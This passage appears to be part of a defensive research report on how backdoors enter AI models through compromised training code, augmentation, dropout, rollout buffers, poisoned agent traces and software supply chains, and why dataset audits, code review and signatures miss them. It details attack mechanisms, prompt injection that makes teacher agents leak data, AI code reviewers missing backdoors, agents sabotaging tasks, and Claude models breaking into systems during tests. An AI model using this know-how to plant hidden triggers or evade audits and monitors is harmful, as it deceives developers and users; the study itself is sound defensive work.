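The two-weight model from the start of this section shows one limit of the method. Its only record has x₂ = 0, so every gradient has a second component of zero. No order or selection of such records can change w₂, which is why the attack there needed the invented input. Shumailov and colleagues say more generally that the gradients of the clean records must vary in every direction, or the attacker cannot produce some updates. They argue that larger datasets make the attack more effective because they give the attacker more gradients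 to choose from.

Later work has not shown pure reordering to be much stronger. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and put them first in the training order, aiming to make some of the model's internal units stop responding. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for normal training. They call the effect modest, and they ran each setting once. Putting 50 chosen pictures first did less damage than putting 20 first, which suggests that some of these small differences are noise.

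### Compromised augmentation

Augmentation code can already alter every picture, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to search for suitable clean batches. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried several attacks of this kind that leave the original dataset clean.

Their simplest attack rotates some pictures by 45 degrees and changes their labels to a single class. Many augmentation recipes include rotation, but here it becomes the trigger. The backdoor worked on 100% of rotated test pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.7 percentage points of normal. Blurring worked equally well. Turning pictures upside down was less effective on CIFAR-100, at 92%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points.

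Another version does not change the labels. It uses AugMix, an augmentation method that blends randomly altered copies of a picture, and replaces the random settings with ones chosen so that the gradient approximates that of a triggered batch. The idea is the same as in the ordering backdoor, but adjusting continuous settings gives a closer match than choosing among clean batches. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a success rate of 95.8% with batches of 128, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might well investigate a drop that large.

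In a third version, a neural network generates the extra training pictures, and the attacker has trained that network to add the trigger to some of them. In the best test on handwritten digits, the backdoor succeeded 99.7% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 99.3% to 83.3%.

An auditor could catch the rotation attack by comparing the labels after augmentation with the labels in storage, since rotating a picture should not change what it shows. Comparing the pictures would be less useful, because legitimate augmentation changes them too. Some legitimate augmentation methods also change the labels, because they mix two pictures together.

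### Where a trace could remain

Attackers can also interfere with the random choices made inside the model during training. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random share of the model's internal units at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023), an attacker picks the units instead. On CIFAR-100, this cut the precision for one class (the share of pictures given that label that belonged to it) from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering overall accuracy. The attack is targeted sabotage and involves no trigger. A complete record of which units were off at each step would be useful evidence, but Yuan and colleagues think keeping one would take too many resources.

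All of these changes leave the stored dataset alone, and their most direct trace is the malicious code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspection could find the code used in their attack, but it is hard to know which code to inspect. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk and the storage manager among the places from which an attacker could control the order of records, and none of these is part of a developer's training script. Malicious code can also arrive with a downloaded model and run during ordinary fine-tuning, as in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026).

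Invented inputs and altered batches are held in memory during training and disappear unless someone logs them. The loss-computation attack also slows training, because it adds a forward pass for each batch it alters and two backward passes when it recalculates the weights between the losses. These passes change the computational graph, the record of operations behind each loss, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose to check against a signed copy. A slow run is weaker evidence than a changed graph, because batch size and hardware also affect running time, and a developer would need to know how long an uncompromised run takes on the same machines.

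The finished weights last longest. In the two-weight model, anyone can see that w₂ is −2, but in a network with millions of weights the backdoor has no such obvious location. Some attacks on AI systems leave even the weights clean. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tampers with the random numbers an image generator uses after training.

The table compares the training-time routes. Its "choice of records" row covers the backdoor attack of Shumailov and colleagues, which repeats some clean records and omits others.

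| Route | What the attacker alters | What the stored dataset shows | Trace in source code | Trace in memory | Trace in running time | Trace in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss computation | The loss, through a term for invented inputs | No change | Code that makes the inputs and adds the term | Triggered copies, their labels and extra intermediate results | Extra passes through the model | A backdoor |
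| Order of records | The sequence or grouping of clean records | No change | The loader, or storage software outside the training code | An order that is not random; sometimes a stand-in model | Time spent ranking records | Lower accuracy |
| Choice of records | Which clean records the model trains on, and how often | No change | The loader, or storage software outside the training code | Repeated and missing records; sometimes a stand-in model | Time spent searching for suitable batches | A backdoor of variable strength |
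| Augmentation | Pictures after loading, and sometimes their labels | No change | The augmentation library, or the weights of a picture generator | Altered pictures, and wrong labels in the simplest version | Noticeable when the code searches for AugMix settings | A backdoor, sometimes with lower accuracy |
| Dropout | Which internal units are off at each step | No change | The dropout function | The pattern of units switched off | Possibly a little, to select the units | Poor performance, sometimes on one class only |

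## Why would a better dataset audit not close the gap?

A better audit would catch more poisoned records. Against an attacker who leaves the records alone, it would do no better than a poor one. The argument for this has two premises:

1. The auditor's verdict depends only on the stored data and its documentation.
2. Two training pipelines can take the same stored data and produce a clean model in one case and a backdoored model in the other.

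It follows that the auditor will reach the same verdict in both cases, so the verdict cannot show which model the developer has.

Some audits involve chance, because the auditor reads a random sample. The verdict may then vary from one audit to the next, but its odds do not depend on the pipeline:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid D, T_{\text{honest}}) = P(\text{pass} \mid D, T_{\text{compromised}})$$

D is the stored data and its documentation, and T is the pipeline that trains on it. A more thorough audit changes both sides by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

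The first premise is nearly a definition. An auditor who also reads the training code or examines the model has more evidence, but is doing more than a dataset audit. The second premise is a factual claim, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov supplied evidence for it by training ImageNet classifiers on the same images with and without their malicious loss code.

An auditor could train a model on the audited data using uncompromised code. This would be evidence about the developer's model only if the auditor compared the two models, and that comparison would be a check on the training run, not the dataset.

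### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 95% of models like the one under review are clean, 3% have a backdoor from poisoned data and 2% have one from compromised code. Clean datasets pass the audit 95% of the time, with false alarms making up the rest, and poisoned datasets pass 20% of the time. A code-compromised model has a clean dataset, so it also passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance of code compromise is

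$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.20 + 0.02 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.019}{0.9275} \approx 2.05\%$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an audit that catches every poisoned dataset.

| Model | Before the audit | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a pass, if no poisoned dataset can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 95% | 97.30% | 97.94% |
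| Data-poisoned | 3% | 20% | 0.65% | 0% |
| Code-compromised | 2% | 95% | 2.05% | 2.06% |

The audit is worth having, since a pass cuts the total chance of a backdoor from 5% to about 2.7%. But the whole reduction comes from a lower chance of data poisoning. The chance of code compromise rises slightly, because a pass makes data poisoning, one of the alternatives, less likely. The ratio of code-compromised to clean models stays at 2 to 95, and more audits of the same files would not change it.

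The example assumes that code compromise is unrelated to the state of the dataset, which may not be quite true. A company that keeps careful data records probably guards its code better than average, so passing the audit could be weak evidence of good overall security. But an attacker who knows that the company audits its data has a reason to attack the code instead.

An attacker can compromise the code without leaving a trace in the dataset, but some attackers will leave one. Malicious code might mistakenly save some of its invented inputs among the training files, and the attack that Rahaman and colleagues demonstrate needs at least one marked record in the stored data. If one in ten code-level attackers left something that the audit always caught, the chance of code compromise after a pass would be 1.85% instead of 2.05%. Lowering it to 1% would require more than half of them to leave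 something the audit caught.

### Logging the batches

The auditor could ask for a log of every batch the model trained on and compare it with the stored dataset. How much this would reveal depends on the attack and on what the log contains.

A log of record numbers would expose the backdoor attack of Shumailov and colleagues, which repeats some clean records and leaves others out. But two of their four attack variants use every record exactly once, so counting records would miss them, and the log must also preserve the order. The auditor then needs to know what order to expect, for example from a random seed that the developer fixed before the run. Shumailov and colleagues say that developers rarely test or enforce random sampling.

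Compromised augmentation changes the pictures themselves, so a list of record numbers would look normal. The log would have to cover the prepared pictures, and 90 passes over ImageNet produce about 115 million of them. Storing a hash of each would save space, but the auditor could check the hashes only by preparing the same pictures again with trusted code.

The loss-computation attack makes its triggered copies after the loader has delivered the batch, so a log kept by the loader would show only clean inputs. A log of the inputs entering the model would include the copies, but no log of batches would reveal tampering with dropout or the starting weights.

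The logger must also run outside the compromised code, because an attacker who can change a batch may be able to change its log entry too. This is hard to ensure when the attacker could be in the operating system or the storage software. Shumailov and colleagues note that different parties may control these components when the model is large. This gives attackers more places to attack, but it might also let the developer give control of the logger to someone who cannot change the training code.

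An auditor can learn things from a trustworthy log that they cannot learn from the stored files. But the log is evidence of what happened during a particular run, so examining it is an audit of execution rather than of the dataset. It also adds the logger to the components the auditor must trust.

### Tracing behaviour back to records

Banerjee and Aarne count data attribution as part of data auditing, a field they call significantly underdeveloped. Attribution methods try to identify which training records caused a given behaviour. They need the trained model, so the first premise no longer holds, and the evidence can differ between an honest and a compromised run.

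Attribution can work very well when poisoned records are the cause. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Starting from prompts that triggered the backdoor, their method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

The investigator in this test already had a prompt that set off the backdoor. A code-level attack may leave no example of the trigger in the dataset, in which case reading the dataset won't reveal it. If someone found the trigger another way, attribution might turn up no record that explained the model's response. That would be a good reason to look at the code, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had compromised it.

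Poisoned data can teach a model something that no record contains. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to give secret responses to secret prompts. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data, and the text that taught them made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. An investigator who searched the data for the behaviour would have found nothing, even though the data caused it. A method that measures each record's influence might still have found the poisoned text.

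Developers also fail to explain behaviour when they have no reason to suspect an attacker. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained similar reasoning, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. An outside auditor would usually have less access than Anthropic's own staff.

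In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether any record from a small trusted set can explain an output, rather than looking for the record that caused it. They treat a failure to find such an explanation as a warning.

Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. It then measures how the loss on the suspect input x and the loss on a trusted record z vary across the copies:

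$$s(x, z) = \text{Corr}_{w}\big[\,\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\,\big]$$

Here w is the weights of a copy and ŷ is the original model's own answer to x, so nobody needs to know the right answer. If the model handles both inputs the same way, the same changes should affect both losses and the correlation will be high. If x triggers a backdoor, its loss depends partly on weights that hardly matter for ordinary inputs, and the correlation will be lower. The final score combines the results for all the trusted records.

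The researchers tested seven backdoor attacks on image models, using a scale on which 0.5 means that a defence has no effect and 1 means that it stops a fully working backdoor without reducing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence. With only 0.1% poisoned, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. In language models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, the method ranked triggered inputs as more suspicious than ordinary ones at least 98% of the time. This held even for a model that had learned to disguise its internal activity, where the best older detector scored 91%.

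The method does not use the training data or any information about the training process, so in principle it could also flag a backdoor from compromised code. A clean, audited dataset might supply the trusted records. But the method examines one input at a time, so it can flag a backdoor only when somebody submits an input containing the trigger. It also takes more compute than detectors that run the model once per input.

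A flagged input can also have an innocent explanation. When we add independent, normally distributed changes of the same typical size to both weights of the two-weight model from the previous section, the losses on two clean inputs are perfectly correlated, while the losses on the clean record (1, 0) and the triggered input (1, 1) have a correlation of only 0.5. But that correlation is also 0.5 in the model without a backdoor, because (1, 1) is unlike anything in the training data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues similarly found that their method distinguished ordinary pictures from those in an unfamiliar dataset.

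### When training creates its own data

In the cases so far, the dataset existed before the training run, so an auditor could have examined it. But in reinforcement learning, much of the data is generated only during the run, as the model acts in an environment such as a game or a website and grading code rewards the results.

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) attacked the rollout buffer, which holds a model's experiences (what it saw, what it did and what reward it got) until the training code uses them. Developers often take it from a public library without inspecting it. The researchers trained agents with a compromised buffer on six Atari games. Without the trigger, the agents performed between 76% and 100% as well as uncompromised ones. When the trigger appeared on screen, the agents took the attacker's chosen action between 23% of the time (in Space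 Invaders) and 100% of the time (in Beam Rider). Even in Space Invaders, the trigger cut the average score by 78%.

An auditor could not have examined the experiences before training. Any copy the developer saved might have come from the compromised buffer. Vyas and colleagues also argue that retraining with the same library would bring the backdoor back, because the fault is in the component rather than in a particular set of weights.

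Developers often train AI agents with a method that falls between using a fixed dataset and reinforcement learning. A strong "teacher" model carries out tasks, the developer saves a trace of what the teacher saw and did, and a smaller "student" model learns from the traces. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls only part of the environment, such as a web page or a tool's output, and has no access to the saved traces. The attacker plants instructions there that cause the teacher to send private information to an outside server. The trace of this action then enters the training data as if it were a good example.

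The researchers tried this on τ-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, and WebArena, which tests them on websites. For WebArena, other models first labelled the traces with a goal and discarded the ones that made little sense, so poisoned traces had to pass both steps. The researchers then showed the student the same planted text and counted how often the student leaked the information.

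| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Training samples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Ordinary task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

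The trigger here is the planted instruction itself, which the students already followed some of the time before training. Training made them follow it nearly every time. It also made them much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at task success would have seen an improvement.

Unlike the loss-computation attack, this one leaves poison in the stored data, so an auditor has a fair chance of finding it. If 5% of the traces are poisoned, a random sample of 100 would include at least one poisoned trace 99.4% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it. Boisvert and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf models that screen for harmful content. On WebArena, the best model caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. On τ-Bench, the highest detection rate was 20.8%, from a model that also flagged 50.3% of the clean samples.

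The researchers did not retrain the students on the filtered data, but they argue that enough poison would survive the filters to plant the backdoor anyway. Their case is stronger for τ-Bench, where 158 poisoned samples would remain. In a separate experiment with poison added directly to the data, 100 samples were enough for a success rate of 97%. On WebArena, about 380 would remain. In the direct experiment, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect and 454 gave a success rate of 99%, so the result with 380 is hard to predict.

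Better screening would help, but it wouldn't remove the source of the poisoned traces. These traces could pass every provenance check, because the developer's own teacher did produce them on the stated date and at the stated website. If the auditor threw them out and the developer collected replacements from the same environment, some of those would be poisoned too. The auditor has to examine the environment to find out why.

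Banerjee and Aarne warn that the training data a compromised model writes for its successors could pass on a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. An audit of that data would then depend on an audit of the model that wrote it.

Grading code belongs in the audit for a similar reason. In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the role of a label, so an attacker who controls the grader can decide what counts as a good answer. A grader that has not been tampered with can also fail to expose a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored τ-Bench model for three further rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Ordinary success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The tasks never contained the trigger, so there was no leak to penalise. Even if the model had leaked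 data, it would still have received the full reward for finishing the task.

### Honest code does not make poisoned data safe

Conversely, a reviewer who examines only the training code cannot tell whether the records are clean or poisoned, because the code is the same in both cases. Souly and colleagues backdoored their models with 250 poisoned documents, without compromising the training code.

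The same is true when nobody has tampered with the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics or coding. They left that program unchanged and poisoned less than 2% of the training set. This planted a backdoor that made models of several sizes give harmful responses without lowering their performance on ordinary tasks.

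Clean records can make poisoned ones more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when a model trained on them alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves because the model has no untriggered cases to compare them with, and the clean examples show that the trigger makes the difference. An auditor who tested suspicious records by fine-tuning a model on them alone could therefore clear records that would plant a backdoor as part of the full dataset.

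## Who can change the training code, and can review catch it?

Before relying on the training code, an auditor needs to know who could have changed it. In most projects the list is long and includes strangers who maintain free software, the services that package their work, the developer's own staff and, increasingly, AI agents.

### Routes to the code

Developers assemble much of their training code from open-source packages. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that three popular repositories, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, each contained several loss computations written for different tasks. Other developers had made thousands of adapted copies, many of them private, with unclear procedures for reviewing changes. An attacker who gets a change accepted into the shared version could reach every project that later updates from it.

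Such an attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's systems. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide to AI security, notes that outside components, including the training framework, can run in the same environment as the training data and the weights. A malicious component might therefore alter either using permissions the developer gave it.

Packages also pass through a build system, which turns source code into the files people install. Anyone who controls the build system can add files that are not in the source, and a reviewer who reads only the source won't see them.

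Model weights often come with their own code, because a new model design needs a program that defines it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that nearly half required users to run code supplied with the model. The paper also cites a larger study that counted over 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which isolated it from the rest of the user's machine. This code can affect training too, because the transformers library computes the loss inside each model's own code. Whoever supplies the model code may therefore also supply the loss computation.

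Employees have a more direct route to the training code. An engineer who can start training jobs can often change the code those jobs run. Someone with access to shared machines may also be able to alter an installed library without submitting the change for review.

AI agents now write a large share of the code at some companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers all merged code, not just training code. An agent might introduce a malicious change through its own faulty behaviour or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read.

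An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM began this way, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. The project ran an experimental platform for AI agents, which proposed code changes using a token (a stored credential that works like a password). The token belonged to the organisation's owner, so anyone who obtained it could change every repository in the project.

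### What attackers have done with this access

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. For about five days, Linux users who installed PyTorch's nightly version, a daily build of unreleased changes, could receive the attacker's package instead of the real one. PyTorch's maintainers said the package collected system information and files, including keys for logging in to other machines. The attacker did not alter PyTorch's source code or stable releases.

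Ultralytics publishes software for training and running models that find objects in pictures. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that in 2024 an attacker released two versions of the software that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The company's founder confirmed this and removed both versions, but users soon reported two more. The attacker controlled a package that people use to train models, but the confirmed use was mining cryptocurrency.

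The first attack on LiteLLM came in March 2026. A criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two versions containing a program that stole credentials and another that installed more malware, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Callum McMahon, a researcher at another company, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer. According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and the cause was a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's release process.

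That explanation is plausible but unproven. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked logs of the scanner's installation between 19 and 24 March and found a clean version in every sampled run. It still considered the scanner the leading public hypothesis, but had no direct proof.

The October release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, also stole credentials. The security company Wiz estimated from public download data that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never loaded LiteLLM, so a training job in the same environment would have started it too.

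This release included a second component that checked every hour for a new address from which to fetch and run code. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) attributes this finding to GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company. The attacker could have used the component to alter a training library on an infected machine, but the confirmed activity was theft.

Only one well-known case targeted training itself. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said that online claims about the scale of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. Reuters reported the following month that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of manipulating code. The alleged saboteur was an insider with legitimate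 access, and ByteDance did not say he had planted a trigger or hidden behaviour in a model.

These five incidents show that attackers can get malicious code into AI software, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments show that malicious training code can plant a backdoor. None of the five is a confirmed case of a backdoor planted through training code.

This is less reassuring if an attack could have gone unnoticed. McMahon found the March malware because it caused havoc on his computer. A loss-computation attack would slow training somewhat but leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so victims could easily miss it. But criminals have good reasons to prefer theft. They can use stolen credentials within hours, whereas a backdoor is useful only if someone deploys the model where the attacker can benefit from it. This applies less to a government or a company insider, who might be willing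 to wait.

Credential theft can also lead to tampering, because a thief with the right cloud credentials could enter a company's training environment and make changes there. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains. A developer that had installed one of these packages would need to replace its stolen credentials and check what they gave access to.

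### Can a reviewer find malicious training code?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that source-code backdoors like theirs "can be discovered by code inspection and analysis." Their loss function contains extra steps that an ordinary one would not. In 2020 they called manual review the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks and urged developers to examine what every change added.

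Their statement is about what a reviewer could find. *Secret Stealing Attacks* provides some evidence on how often reviewers do find it. The researchers wrote malicious model code that made a model memorise secrets from the user's fine-tuning data, then audited the complete project. Four static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, raised no alerts. Two AI models also reviewed the project, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither identified an attempt to plant a backdoor or extract training data.

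If the 30 AI reviews had been independent and equally likely to succeed, finding nothing in all of them would put the chance of success per review below about 10%, with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.095$$

That calculation applies only to this attack. Thirty reviews of one project are weak evidence of how well the same models would detect malicious code written by someone else. The researchers also wrote the attack they tested and had an interest in making it hard to find.

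The AI reviewers did describe the code as non-standard. A developer could refuse to run unusual model code until somebody had explained it. But people ship code with their models largely because the designs are unusual, so this rule would delay many harmless models too. The researchers acknowledge that the attack remains in the source code and that a person who traced the data flow by hand might find it.

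Research on misbehaving AI agents is more encouraging. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (2025), Ward, van der Weij and colleagues told agents to sabotage the machine-learning tasks they were given, including by implanting backdoors. Other language models monitoring the agents were good at detecting sabotage of the code. Combining several monitors' judgements also helped, but the researchers doubted that monitoring would be reliable enough when the stakes are high. Monitoring an agent while it works is also easier in one respect than reviewing a finished package, because the monitor can see how the code was written.

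Reviewers also miss honest mistakes. LiteLLM (2026) describes a change that stopped the library from reusing earlier work when it passed certain requests to Amazon's cloud service. Affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. The requests still succeeded and the answers were correct, so the only signs were the bill and a lower rate of reuse. The fault lasted six days, and LiteLLM acknowledged that its testing and review did not catch it. A backdoor does not raise the bill once training is over, and whoever writes it is trying to avoid attention.

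Even a careful review of the source code would not have caught either malicious LiteLLM release; someone had to inspect the published packages. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites an analysis by the security company Endor Labs, which found that the malicious code in the March packages was not in the project's public source repository. In October, GMO Flatt Security found that the published package contained three files that were not in the source for that version. When LiteLLM's team investigated the March attack, it checked the last 20 versions by hand, had an outside company review them, and reported no signs of compromise. This is useful evidence about those 20 versions, but the reviewers knew what kind of malware to look for.

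### Testing what the loss code computes

Automated tests can catch some changes that a reader would miss. But in 2020, the tests for the three codebases that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked only the shape of the loss, meaning how its numbers were arranged, and not whether the numbers were correct. A malicious loss function that returns a single number, as a normal one does, passes these tests.

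The two-weight model from earlier shows what a better test might find. Here the attacker's code averages the loss on the stored record, (1, 0), which has target 1, and the loss on the invented input, (1, 1), which has target −1.

| Test | Honest code | Compromised code |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss | One number | One number |
| Loss when both weights are 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient when both weights are 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
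| Loss when the weights are (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Checking the value of the loss is not enough if the test uses an untrained model. With both weights at zero, the model gives the same loss on the stored record and the invented input, so averaging the two losses doesn't change the result. The same would happen with an image classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 labels, because its loss is about 6.9 for any label, including the attacker's.

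A partly trained model gives a clearer result. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct label of an ordinary picture, and 0.001 to the attacker's label when the picture contains the trigger. The normal loss is 0.69. Averaging it with the attacker's loss gives 3.80, so a test that compares the computed loss with the expected value would fail.

Comparing gradients is better still. In the table, they differ even at the starting weights, where the losses agree.

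A test's expected values must come from somewhere other than the code being tested. A developer could work them out by hand for a small example or use a separate implementation. If the developer instead runs the suspect code and saves its output as the right answer, the test will only detect later changes.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that GPU results vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system, which makes exact comparisons difficult. A small test can avoid some of this variation by running on a CPU with a fixed random seed, and it can allow for small differences. A wide tolerance would be risky, though, because an attacker's low-weight loss term might change the results by less than the tolerance.

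A passing test shows only how the code behaved during the test. The published loss-computation attack has an option to start only when the model is nearly trained, which saves computing time. With that option, a short test on an untrained model would never run the malicious part. Loss tests also don't cover the order of the records, the augmentation or which units dropout switches off, so each of these would need its own test. A developer could test dropout, for example, by running the function many times and checking that it switches off every unit about equally often.

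### Pinned versions and delayed updates

Pinning a dependency means recording the exact version of a package to install, so a new release does not enter the training environment automatically. A stricter form also records the file's hash, so the installer rejects any file that differs from the one the developer chose, even if it has the same version number.

Pinning helped during the March attack. According to BoostSecurity Labs, a LiteLLM maintainer said that people who ran LiteLLM through Docker, which distributes a program together with everything it needs, were unaffected because those builds used pinned versions. In October, the attacker also published malicious Docker images. Help Net Security reports that for more than two and a half hours, anyone who asked Docker for the "latest" version received one. Pinning an earlier image by its hash would have prevented this.

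A pin proves that the installed file is the one the developer chose. If that file was already malicious, the pin preserves it, just as a dataset manifest preserves a poisoned page. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the developer must eventually update and needs a way to judge the new version.

One simple defense is to wait before installing new packages. GMO Flatt Security runs a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, and it said the October release harmed none of the service's users. PyPI had removed that release within two hours. The March packages were available for about 40 minutes, so a three-day wait would have avoided them as well.

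Waiting works because other people install the package first and notice a problem. They can reasonably be expected to notice malware that steals credentials or crashes computers, but they are much less likely to notice code that changes what a model learns. The first users might finish training and deploy their models without seeing anything wrong, and three days is hardly long enough for some training runs to finish.

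### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets people check who released a file. The publisher's software computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly that file. OWASP recommends signatures and checksums for source code, models and components from suppliers.

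LiteLLM signed its Docker images before the October attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists protections the project had added after March: releases went through a private repository, PyPI accepted packages through a designated publishing process, and only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) had also announced isolated environments and stronger security checks for the new release process.

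The attacker got around these protections in 11 days, using an exposed master key for the agent platform. Someone at LiteLLM had accidentally put the key in a public repository on 27 May. The Vanguard USA reports that the team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, the attacker used it to reach the platform and take the owner's token, then used the owner's access to obtain tokens for two engineers.

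To deliver bug fixes every day, LiteLLM had meanwhile temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release without the laptop. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Requiring two engineers was meant to ensure that two people agreed to each release, but the system could check only that two accounts had been used.

The attacker also used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the release instructions and change them. The build then took its source from the repository Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. In its summary, LiteLLM says its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

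The signatures were therefore genuine, and they correctly showed that the packages came from LiteLLM's official release process. But they did not show that the instructions given to that process were legitimate. A customer who treated a valid signature as proof of safety would have installed the malware with more confidence than one who checked nothing.

LiteLLM then replaced its release-signing key in October and switched to keyless signing in November. Keyless signing uses a short-lived certificate to identify the process that made the file, so there is no long-lived key in storage for an attacker to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker used the real process and the certificate would have identified it correctly.

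### Recording where a build came from

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code, instructions and build service produced a file, so it gives more detail than a signature alone. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, defines levels of trust in these records. The first level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to keep builds separate from one another and to keep the signing key away from build steps that the project's developers write, so that those steps cannot forge the record.

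Help Net Security reports that in the October attack, the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the lookalike repository as the source. That name differed from the expected one by a single hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. A program that compared the two names would have found the difference at once and could have refused to install the image.

Provenance helps only if someone decides in advance what the record should contain and then checks that it does. In this case, even a record at SLSA's third level would have been accurate and properly signed, so someone would have had to spot the warning in its contents.

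The attacker could have avoided a mismatch by putting the malware in the real repository, which the owner's token probably allowed, but then reviewers could have seen it. The main benefit of checking provenance is that it leaves an attacker fewer places to put malicious code outside the source that people review, though it doesn't prove that the code is safe.

No one who can change a release or training process should also be able to erase its records, including logs of training batches. Help Net Security's early account of the attack says that the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release process, which limited what investigators could learn. LiteLLM later said that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so these details may have changed.

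### Clean source and compromised programs

A build is reproducible if the same source, instructions and build environment always produce exactly the same file. An independent person can then repeat the build and compare hashes. If the hashes match, nobody has to trust the original build service's account of what it did, as they do with provenance. If someone had rebuilt LiteLLM 1.107.0 reproducibly from its official source, the hashes would have differed because of the three extra files in the published package. GMO Flatt Security found those files with a simpler check, by comparing the contents of the package and the source.

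A match proves only that the file corresponds to the source. If the source contains a malicious loss function, every correct rebuild will contain it too. Both builders may also depend on the same compromised tools.

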